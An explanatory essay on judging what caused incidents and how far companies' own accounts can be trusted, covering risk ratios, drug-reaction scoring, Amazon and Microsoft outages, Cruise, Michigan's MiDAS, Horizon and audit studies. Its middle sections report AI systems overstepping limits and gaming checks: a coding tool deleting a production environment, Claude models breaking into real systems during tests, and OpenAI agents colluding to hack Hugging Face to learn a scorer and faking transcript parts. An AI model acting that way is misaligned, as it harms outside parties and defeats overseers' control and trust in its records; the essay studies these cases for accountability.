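Suppose pharmacists who use an AI tool to enter prescriptions make 3 dosing errors per 1,000 prescriptions, and pharmacists who don't use it make 2. The relative risk (RR) is the risk with the system divided by the risk without it, here 3/2, or 1.5. The probability that a particular error made with the tool would not have happened without it is

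1 − 1/RR = 1 − 1/1.5 = 1/3

Out of every three errors with the tool, two would have happened anyway and one is extra. The rates don't show which one is extra, so each error has a one-third chance of being the extra one. If the tool doubled the risk, that chance would be one half, which is why a relative risk of 2 matters in some court cases.

The formula works only if the two groups are comparable. If pharmacists use the tool only for complicated prescriptions, they might have made 3 errors per 1,000 on those prescriptions without it, in which case the tool would have added no errors.

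It also assumes that the tool never prevents an error. Suppose the tool prevents one of the two errors that pharmacists would otherwise have made. Then only one of the three errors made with the tool would have happened anyway, so the tool caused the other two, and the probability is two thirds. If the tool prevents both, it caused all three, and the probability is 1. Without this assumption, the same rates are compatible with any probability from one third to 1.

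Many AI systems both prevent and cause errors, so this is a serious problem. In the earlier delivery van example, the driving aid cut accidents from 100 to 60, so RR is 0.6. The formula then gives −0.67, which can't be a probability.

Estimating the rates is hard too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 3 and 2 errors per 1,000, a pharmacy chain would need about 39,000 prescriptions in each group. Few deployers will have a comparison group that large when something goes wrong.

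Evidence from the incident itself can greatly change the probability that the tool caused it. The tool's users make 30 errors in 10,000 prescriptions, and if both assumptions hold, the tool caused 10 of them. Suppose the tool suggested the wrong dose in 9 of those 10, and in 4 of the 20 errors that pharmacists would have made anyway. If the log of a new error shows a wrong suggestion, the probability that the tool caused the error rises from 33% to 69% (9 out of 13). If it doesn't, the probability falls to 6% (1 out of 17). In practice nobody knows these proportions, so investigators have to judge how much weight to give a clue.

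### How doctors judge a suspected drug reaction

Doctors face this problem when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine and they have to decide whether the medicine caused the illness. *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Naranjo et al., 1981) breaks that decision into ten scored questions.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
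| Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or taking an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused the reaction on its own? | −1 | +2 |
| Did the reaction return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 |
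| Did the reaction get worse with a higher dose or milder with a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted in a similar way to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Did any objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

An answer of "unknown" scores 0. A total of 9 or more means the drug was a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

Suppose a patient develops a rash after starting a drug (+2) that is known to cause rashes (+1). The rash fades when she stops taking it (+1), her doctor has examined the rash (+1), and nothing else seems likely to have caused it (+2). The total is 7, so the drug is a probable cause. If the doctor then learns that she had also changed her washing powder, the score for other causes might fall from +2 to −1. The total would then be 4, making the drug a possible cause. The question about other causes is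 one of the three that can change the total most, and to answer it the doctor has to imagine what would have happened without the drug.

The World Health Organization and its drug monitoring centre in Uppsala have a simpler system, the WHO-UMC categories. Assessors ask whether the timing fits, whether disease or another drug could explain the event, and what happened when the patient stopped the drug and, in some cases, restarted it. A case is "certain" if the answers are convincing throughout, "probable" if other explanations are unlikely, "possible" if they are also plausible, and "unlikely" if the timing makes a connection improbable and something else explains the event. Two further categories cover cases that need more data and cases that nobody can assess because the information is too thin or contradictory. New York's checkbox has no equivalent of either, so a blank box can mean "no"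 or "we couldn't tell".

Assessors agree much more often when they have specific questions to answer. Naranjo and colleagues had two physicians and four pharmacists judge 63 suspected reactions independently. Pairs of assessors chose the same category 38% to 63% of the time when they had only definitions of the four categories, and 83% to 92% of the time when they used the scored questions. Agreement corrected for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, also rose, from a range of 0.21 to 0.40 to a range of 0.69 to 0.86.

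This shows that the scale makes judgments more consistent, but they can still be wrong. If the scale gives too many points for timing, every assessor will blame the drug too often. Nobody could check the 63 answers against the truth, because nobody knew what would have happened to those patients without the drug.

A judgment about cause can also affect which category someone chooses on a report form. US rules require manufacturers to report deaths that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports in Categories Other Than Death* (Lalani et al., 2021) estimates that about 31,500 reports filed as injuries, malfunctions or other events described a death. The estimate comes from searching almost three decades of reports for wording that suggested a patient had died, then reading a sample. Some reporters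 may have ticked the wrong box, while others may have decided that the device wasn't to blame. The FDA reviews every report filed as a death but not every report in the other categories, so a mistaken judgment about cause could keep a death from getting that review.

Much of the drug safety method would carry over to AI. Investigators can ask whether the system had failed this way before, whether the errors stopped when staff switched it off, and what else changed that week. They can also give the system the same inputs again to see whether it repeats the error, a test that is often too dangerous with a patient. But they need the records to do any of this, and in most public disputes about AI incidents, only the company has them.

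### Amazon and the coding tool

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down for 13 hours. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, which published their account in February 2026, that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes to a system. They said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error" and that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved.

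The two sides agree on more than their labels suggest. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The same article reports that the AI tools had the same level of permission as a human operator and that no colleague had to approve their changes. The chain of events, on this account, was roughly as follows:

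1. Amazon's controls gave an engineer, and therefore Kiro, very broad permissions.
2. The engineer let Kiro make changes without a second person checking them.
3. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system.
4. The service went down.

People who start from the third step will call this an AI error, while those who start from the first or second will call it a human one. If the report is accurate, the outage probably needed all three. Kiro couldn't have deleted the system with narrower permissions, and the permissions it had would have done no harm that day if its plan had been more cautious. So both labels are defensible, and neither side has shown that the other's is false.

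"Coincidence" is a stronger claim than "user error". If AI's involvement was a coincidence, the engineer would also have taken the system down working by hand, without Kiro. The broad permissions show that the engineer could have done this, but not that they would have. It's hard to see why someone fixing a system by hand would choose to delete it, although people sometimes make such mistakes.

Amazon is well placed to investigate this. It could count the changes its engineers made with and without AI tools, and how many of each led to an outage. If the changes were otherwise similar, the ratio of the two outage rates would give a relative risk to use in the formula above. Amazon could also run Kiro on the same task many times in a test environment and count how often it deleted everything.

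Outsiders could do neither. Amazon had an internal report on the cause but never shared it publicly, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Readers had to choose between the account of four unnamed people and that of a company with an interest in selling the tool. Amazon's published rebuttal of the story, which GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* called "unusually pointed", was still a self-report.

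A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages in Amazon's online shop. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". It said its systems had allowed an engineering team's user error to have a broader impact than it should have. It also pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. But Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Fortune also reports, citing CNBC, that someone deleted the reference before the staff meeting about the outages.

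The deletion could be a correction or a cover-up. An engineer may have written the first draft on a hunch and removed the line once the evidence came in, as a careful investigator should, or a manager may have removed it because it was embarrassing. To tell which, an outsider would need to know who made the edit and what they had learned since the first draft. The draft is weak evidence that AI caused the outages, but fairly good evidence that somebody at Amazon had considered it a plausible factor.

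### Microsoft's denial

Microsoft published far more about its outage of 12 and 13 November 2026, which cut off most users of its Exchange email service. While still restoring the service, it said the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. Microsoft blamed an earlier upgrade to network capacity and promised a full report after its review.

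Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026), which followed on 15 November, gives three main causes. A fix that Microsoft began installing in July contained a hidden defect that could make servers freeze under certain kinds of load. About fifteen hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meetings service, onto the servers that handled email. Nearly 14% of those servers' capacity was out of service because of an unrelated problem the day before. As servers froze, their traffic moved to the remaining ones and overwhelmed those too, until more than 80% had stopped responding.

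The July fix had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble, and Microsoft believes the missing capacity would have done no harm by itself. If the outage required all three conditions, removing any one of them would have prevented it, and it makes no sense to assign the defect a percentage of the cause. A company could then truthfully blame whichever condition it found least embarrassing.

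The opposite problem arises when either of two errors would have been enough to cause the incident. Suppose an AI system and a clerk both approve the same fraudulent invoice, and the company requires only one approval. If either had not approved it, the other's approval would still have let the payment through, so under the "but for" test neither counts as a cause of the loss. Anyone who asks only whether the loss would have happened without the AI will miss this kind of failure.

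Customers can compare the timeline in Microsoft's report with their own records, but the report doesn't help them check the statement about AI. "Not related to AI" could mean that no AI agent was making changes when the servers failed. It could also mean that AI had no part in writing or testing the July fix. That claim is much broader, and checking it would take a search through months-old development records. The report's account of the root cause doesn't cover how engineers wrote the fix. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that Microsoft didn't specify what the summer fix was for and had nothing further to share when the Associated Press asked.

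None of this is evidence that AI was involved. Servers froze under heavy load before anyone used AI to write code, and Microsoft's explanation is plausible without AI involvement. But outsiders can't easily confirm the company's denial, which it made before finishing its review.

The outage at the National Security Agency (NSA) a few days later shows how far back a causal chain can go. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed it on the rush to patch flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. AI had helped to find those flaws. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that some systems did "not come back up" after the patches. Without AI, the NSA might not have been patching that week, so AI may well pass the "but for" test. Yet hardly anyone would call the outage an AI error, because finding the flaws was useful and the failure happened during the repair.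 An incident form with a question about whether AI was "involved" should specify how far back the deployer needs to look.

### Anthropic reruns its own incidents

Companies that build AI models can test causal claims in ways that Amazon's and Microsoft's critics could not. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. In each test, the model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

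In July, Anthropic first explained the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet they had reached was simulated, and the company accepted this. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, despite strong evidence against it, and that the models had been reckless. It admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' statements of their beliefs.

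The revision went against the usual pattern of self-serving attribution, because it moved blame from a faulty set-up to Anthropic's own product. The company had also been preparing the transcripts of the models' thoughts and actions for outside reviewers at METR, so it knew that others could check its explanation.

Much of the new evidence came from rerunning the incidents. Anthropic took the transcript of the most serious one, which involved a model called Claude Mythos 5, cut it off at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and had the model continue from there many times. This resembles the drug safety question about giving the patient the drug again, except that investigators can change one detail and keep everything before it the same.

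Anthropic reran the incident and, just before the model committed to its harmful plan, added signs that the target was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When another version stated outright that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A mistaken belief about the target therefore explains part of what happened, but stronger hints would probably not have stopped the model.

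Reruns also show how much a single incident can depend on chance. In one of the other cases, an internal research model stopped its attack after recognising that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic reran the case, the model kept attacking on most attempts, so someone who read only the original transcript might overestimate how safe the model was once it understood the situation. Because an AI model can act differently each time, the counterfactual for one incident is often a probability rather than a definite outcome.

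The method has weaknesses. The edits can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and each rerun starts from text that already includes the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may encourage more of it. Anthropic also used AI models to classify most of the results, and staff couldn't check them all. The company trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions more than the reruns, because researchers have more practice with them. This is a little surprising, since the company's mistake in July was relying on the written reasoning.

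Anthropic also examined its training data to find out why Claude Mythos 5 reasoned this way, and found no single root cause. It believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* emphasises the open connection. It describes a supply-chain problem "rather than four independent model failures", because the same outside company had built all four tests. The Amazon argument applies here too, since the open connection and the model's behaviour were both necessary. Which one readers call the cause depends on whether they want to fix the tests or the model.

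### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate a different incident. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found in six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

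| | Anthropic's assessment | METR's investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | The company's own staff | Three outside researchers |
| Transcripts | Anthropic's own, with three incidents studied in depth | About 1,300, supplied by OpenAI |
| Rerunning the main model | Yes | No |
| Origins of the behaviour in training | Examined, with no single cause found | Outside the agreed scope |
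| Period under study | Chosen by Anthropic | Chosen by OpenAI |
| Final say over confidential details | Anthropic | OpenAI |

The outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which led them to look for ways to cheat.

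Access to more records made the findings more reliable. On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out how incomplete this set was, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 from a broader search. The researchers then randomly sampled 100 of the agents' messages and tried to trace each one to a transcript. From this they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, which is a much better basis for confidence than a company's assurance that it has handed everything over.

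The team also couldn't test what the main model behind the attack would have done with clearer instructions or tasks that were possible to complete, because the model was no longer available, even to OpenAI's own researchers. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked small parts of the record as experiments. The team found no sign of larger alterations but couldn't rule them out. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of that model, and the researchers noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

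OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms" and called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

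Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day. The METR team had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work. A reader who saw the two documents side by side could easily mistake them for an audited company report.

Anthropic could investigate why its model acted as it did, but readers have to trust the company's choice of experiments and its interpretation of the results. METR could give a more independent account of what OpenAI's agents did, but it could not explain how training had led them to act that way. That is one of the questions METR most wants such investigations to answer. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR access, for an initial eight weeks, to its staff and to transcripts from before and after its own incidents.

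## What audits and investigations found when they checked operators' accounts

Regulators, courts and hired law firms can sometimes get the internal records that outsiders lacked in the Amazon and Microsoft disputes. They have used such records to expose false statements, but they have also found paperwork that omitted what a hundred colleagues knew and a law that let employers decide whether they had anything to report.

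### The crash report that stopped too early

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It had not detected that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had to describe the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, whose form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the report Cruise filed the next day and the required ten-day update both left out the dragging. Cruise first described the dragging in one of these reports on 3 November, a month after the crash.

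Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. According to the firm's report, published by Cruise (2024), more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October.

Cruise left its crash reports largely to a paralegal, who said he hadn't known that the pedestrian was dragged. Colleagues who reviewed his first draft changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed the dragging. Before filing the update, he asked colleagues if there was any news about the incident, and in particular about the pedestrian. One answered "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had heard nothing about her medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and reported that there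 were no updates. Cruise's rules required him to get approval only if he decided there was something to add.

Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video of the accident rather than explain what had happened. Whether officials learned the most important fact, that the car had dragged a woman underneath it, therefore depended on the internet connection and on somebody asking the right question. At three of the meetings, connection problems probably stopped officials from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging. At another meeting that day, with the city's police, fire and transport departments, the video played without trouble. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, the group watched the video up to half a dozen times, and Cruise's staff confirmed that the car had moved with the woman underneath.

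Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed the taxi for the whole accident. They wanted everyone to know that a human driver had hit the woman first, which was true. But the dragging was a separate harm, and it would not have happened if the taxi had stayed where it was. Cruise concentrated on the part of the accident that somebody else had caused. Self-serving attribution would produce this pattern, whether or not anyone planned it.

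Investigators disagree about whether anyone at Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence it had seen did not establish such an intent. But in November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

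Neither conclusion is as firm as a verdict after a trial. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, did not interview the regulators, and could not question some former staff. It also couldn't establish for certain which video Cruise had shown California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Cruise had good reasons to settle, because the agreement lets it avoid prosecution if it keeps to the terms for three years. When state officials later raised concerns about the video, one Cruise employee messaged another that the company had shown them all of it, "But they did not notice." That message is consistent with either conclusion.

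NHTSA had separately fined Cruise $1.5 million. Under the settlement, Cruise reviewed all its earlier crash reports and added missing details about its driving system to four of them. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries, so Cruise had left details out of reports on minor crashes as well as the one accident that could have ruined the company.

### Michigan's fraud findings

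In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a $47 million computer system that looked for signs of unemployment benefit fraud. It could find people guilty of fraud, bill them and take their tax refunds without any employee making a decision. Many people would not call MiDAS AI, because it followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but the agency relied on it much as other deployers rely on AI. Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) reported that state officials credited the system with saving money and rooting out fraud.

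Each fraud finding was a judgment about cause, since state law required the agency to establish that an intentional false statement or omission had caused an overpayment. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how MiDAS reached these findings.

MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. If the employer had not broken the wages down by week, MiDAS divided them equally among the 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $650 a week for four weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other nine. If her employer reported only the $2,600 total, MiDAS would record $200 for every week, and she would appear to have hidden that amount each week she claimed benefits.

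MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire, often through an online account that people had little reason to check once their benefits had ended. If she didn't answer within 10 days, or 14 by post, the system treated her as having misled the agency on purpose. It also recorded intentional fraud if she picked "I needed the money" when asked why she believed she was entitled to benefits, even if she had just denied giving false information. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, with interest of 1% a month.

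Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a first check of some of these cases found the system wrong 93% of the time. That figure is still widely quoted, but the agency later reviewed many more cases. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for people who had not appealed.

| How the agency first reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud finding reversed |
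|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| **Both** | **62,784** | **about 70%** |

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money but had not intended fraud. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to answer the questionnaire, whatever the person had done. The reversal rate therefore measures how often the agency lacked grounds for its accusation, which is not quite the same as how often the accused were innocent.

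The agency's descriptions of the errors also varied. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave averaged wages as a reason for 72% of reversals in an interim count of cases with some staff involvement. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reported on internal records that pointed to a failure in importing data, so that the system often accused people without all the information it needed. These explanations can overlap, because a system that lacks weekly wages has to estimate them.

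Findings that involved an investigator held up better, but their reversal rate was still high, at 44%. Staff may have received cases with better evidence, so the table can't show how much their involvement helped. Some of that involvement may have been slight, since employees could make findings using the same decision rules as the computer, according to the court opinion.

This also makes it hard to say how many findings were automatic. During a lawsuit, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% may have come from what the plaintiffs called "auto-adjudication". In its own review, it classified 64% of the cases in the table as "by computer". The two figures are probably based on different definitions, and someone who heard only the first would think the computer had played a minor part.

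The agency had earlier signs of trouble. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported the state auditor's finding that judges had affirmed only 8% of the agency's appealed misrepresentation cases. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some of the other 92% were dismissed or sent back rather than decided in the person's favour. Still, 8% was low enough to justify checking the cases nobody had appealed. The agency said it generally agreed with the audit and added that "more importantly" nobody had breached its servers.

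Automation also removed an informal check, which was that staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties too harsh. A contractor had recommended automation partly to change that culture. An agency that judged such a system by how much fraud it found would mistake false accusations for successes.

The errors were expensive for the people accused. The agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman and took his tax refund before accepting that he had neither misled it nor received money he wasn't owed, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). The court allowed him and others to seek damages. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that in January 2024 a lower court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

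### The Post Office and Horizon

The UK Post Office defended a faulty system for much longer. Its Horizon software, supplied by Fujitsu, was an ordinary accounting program, not AI. From 1999 it recorded transactions at thousands of local branches, most of them run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster responsible, and it insisted for years that the software was robust. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions.

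A group of 555 claimants took the Post Office to the High Court, where experts for both sides examined Fujitsu's records of known errors. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied.

Each time the Post Office blamed a subpostmaster for missing money, it made an incident attribution, a judgment about whether the money would still have appeared to be missing if the Horizon software had worked properly. Subpostmasters who suspected a bug could rarely prove it, because Fujitsu held the error records. The Post Office treated the lack of proof as evidence against them, and each conviction seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable.

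Fujitsu already had better records, but they were not enough to prevent this. The public inquiry led by Wyn Williams concluded in 2025 that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors.

### Employers who decide whether the law applies

Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to them. The law covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

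These duties apply only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight is therefore exempt. That exemption depends on the employer's judgment of how the tool influences decisions, but recruiters may not know how much a low score affected their opinion of an applicant.

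For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers might have been breaking the law, had no tool that it covered, or decided that theirs didn't count. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which. New York State's blank layoff forms are ambiguous in the same way.

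The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had looked at 32 companies and identified one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 potential instances at the same companies. These instances are only potential, since the auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. But the difference also shows that a finding of compliance means little unless the check is thorough.

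### Why these cases can't supply an error rate

Investigators examined Cruise, Michigan and the Post Office because something already looked wrong. Such cases are useful for learning how false accounts arise, but not for estimating how common they are.

Suppose deployers file 1,000 incident reports, of which 50 are false, and complaints lead investigators to examine 20 of the false reports and 10 of the accurate ones. They will find that two-thirds of these are false, although the true rate is 5%. If 300 of the 1,000 reports were false and investigators still examined 20 false and 10 accurate ones, they would again find that two-thirds were false, although the true rate would be 30%.

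This problem only partly affects Michigan's figures. The agency reviewed tens of thousands of findings whether or not anyone had complained about them, so 70% is a reasonable estimate of how often it reversed fraud findings that people had not appealed. The figure shouldn't be applied to other states, because Michigan's problems were serious enough to attract lawsuits and federal reviewers. Cruise's review also covered all of its old crash reports, but the company conducted that review itself.

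To estimate how often self-reports are wrong in general, someone has to check reports that nobody suspects. The hospital record reviews did this by sampling patients at random. Accountants and pollution inspectors have checked companies' statements about themselves in a similar way.

### What companies and their auditors found

After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, the United States required listed companies to assess their own financial controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. A control might require two people to approve each large payment. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test the controls, so researchers can compare the auditor's findings with the company's.

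In *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*, Bedard and Graham (2011) used auditors' confidential working files to check companies' assessments of their own internal controls. The companies did most of the testing, but the auditors discovered about three-quarters of the weaknesses that were still unfixed when the companies had to report. The companies also tended to rate weaknesses as less severe than the auditors did. They had a reason to, because they must publicly disclose only weaknesses in the most severe category.

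Companies don't necessarily miss three-quarters of their weaknesses, because the auditors' share is of the weaknesses left unfixed at the deadline. Suppose a company has 120 weaknesses, finds 90 and fixes 80 of those in time. That leaves 40 unfixed, including the 30 it missed. If the auditors find those 30, they have found three-quarters of the unfixed weaknesses, even though the company found three-quarters of the total.

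The difference in severity ratings is harder to explain this way, because both sides were rating the same weaknesses. The auditors weren't neutral either, since they could be blamed for a problem they had played down, but at least their interests differed from the operators'.

### The Gujarat experiment

Auditors can also give false reports, especially if the company they audit chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

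Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in a randomized trial of 473 factories. About half continued as before. For the rest, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random, so factories could no longer choose.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the factory.
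- Independent engineers returned to a random selection of factories and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke. The engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings were bunched just below the limit. Honest errors would not produce this pattern, because they would make some readings too high as well as too low.

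Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions. Evidently, the factories knew that the regulator could act on the more truthful reports.

Since the researchers introduced the changes together, comparing the two groups can't show which change mattered most. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, because an auditor who no longer fears losing a customer could still save effort by inventing the numbers.

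Quinn Emanuel's position at Cruise was closer to the old system than the new one, because Cruise hired and paid the firm. The published findings still embarrassed Cruise's leaders. OpenAI did not pay METR for its investigation, but OpenAI chose the period under study and supplied the transcripts.

### When checks supported the deployer

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find a violation themselves, disclose it promptly and fix it. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that disclosed violations this way later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators inspected these companies less after they came forward, and the results suggest that this trust was justified.

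Companies chose whether to disclose, so those that did may have had managers who already planned to clean up. Fewer inspections could also mean inspectors missed more violations, though this would not explain the better environmental performance. In an earlier study, Short and Toffel found that companies were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other action against them. Voluntary reporting therefore seems to work best where companies think someone might find the violation anyway.

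Investigators have also confirmed important parts of deployers' accounts of AI incidents. Cruise correctly said that a human driver had caused the first collision. The police found that driver "most at fault", and the video showed the human driver's car hitting the woman first. Cruise had the video within minutes, while the fire department's first public statement mentioned only the driverless car.

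Partial checks are risky because a regulator that tested only Cruise's main claim would have confirmed it and might then have trusted the rest of the report. NHTSA learned of the dragging only by watching the full video, which Cruise sent a few hours after their meeting. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

### How far this evidence applies to AI

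The Gujarat engineers could return to a chimney and measure the smoke again. The chimney might be cleaner or dirtier by then, but over hundreds of factories the differences should largely cancel out. A second investigator can check some statements about AI in a similar way, by reading the same logs, replaying a crash from the car's sensor data, or giving a model the same task again. A regulator could have found the details missing from Cruise's crash reports by comparing a random selection of them with the videos, without relying on anyone at Cruise to mention them.

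Claims about jobs and productivity are much harder to recheck, because even an auditor who has read all of a company's contracts, plans and emails has to estimate what would have happened without the AI system. Assigning auditors at random and paying them independently would give them less reason to slant that estimate, but it wouldn't make the estimate any easier. These reforms would therefore probably help less here than they did in Gujarat, where the improvement was large.

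Accounting also has the advantage of agreed terms, which AI lacks. In Bedard and Graham's study, companies and auditors disagreed about severity but used the same legal categories. In New York City, an employer and an auditor may disagree about whether the law covers a hiring tool at all. Comparing their findings would then confuse errors about the tool with different readings of the law.

Another difficulty is that very few organisations can investigate the behaviour of a leading AI model, whereas Gujarat had enough qualified audit firms to assign them by lottery. One such organisation, METR, has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. It needs their cooperation to continue, so it has some of the same reasons for caution as an auditor who depends on repeat customers, even if it takes no fee. A regulator could reduce this pressure by requiring access by law, so that a company could not refuse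 the next visit because of a critical report.

Many more people could check simpler systems, such as hiring tools and benefits software. Michigan could have discovered its problem without AI specialists by picking 100 fraud findings at random, phoning the people concerned and asking their employers which weeks they had worked.

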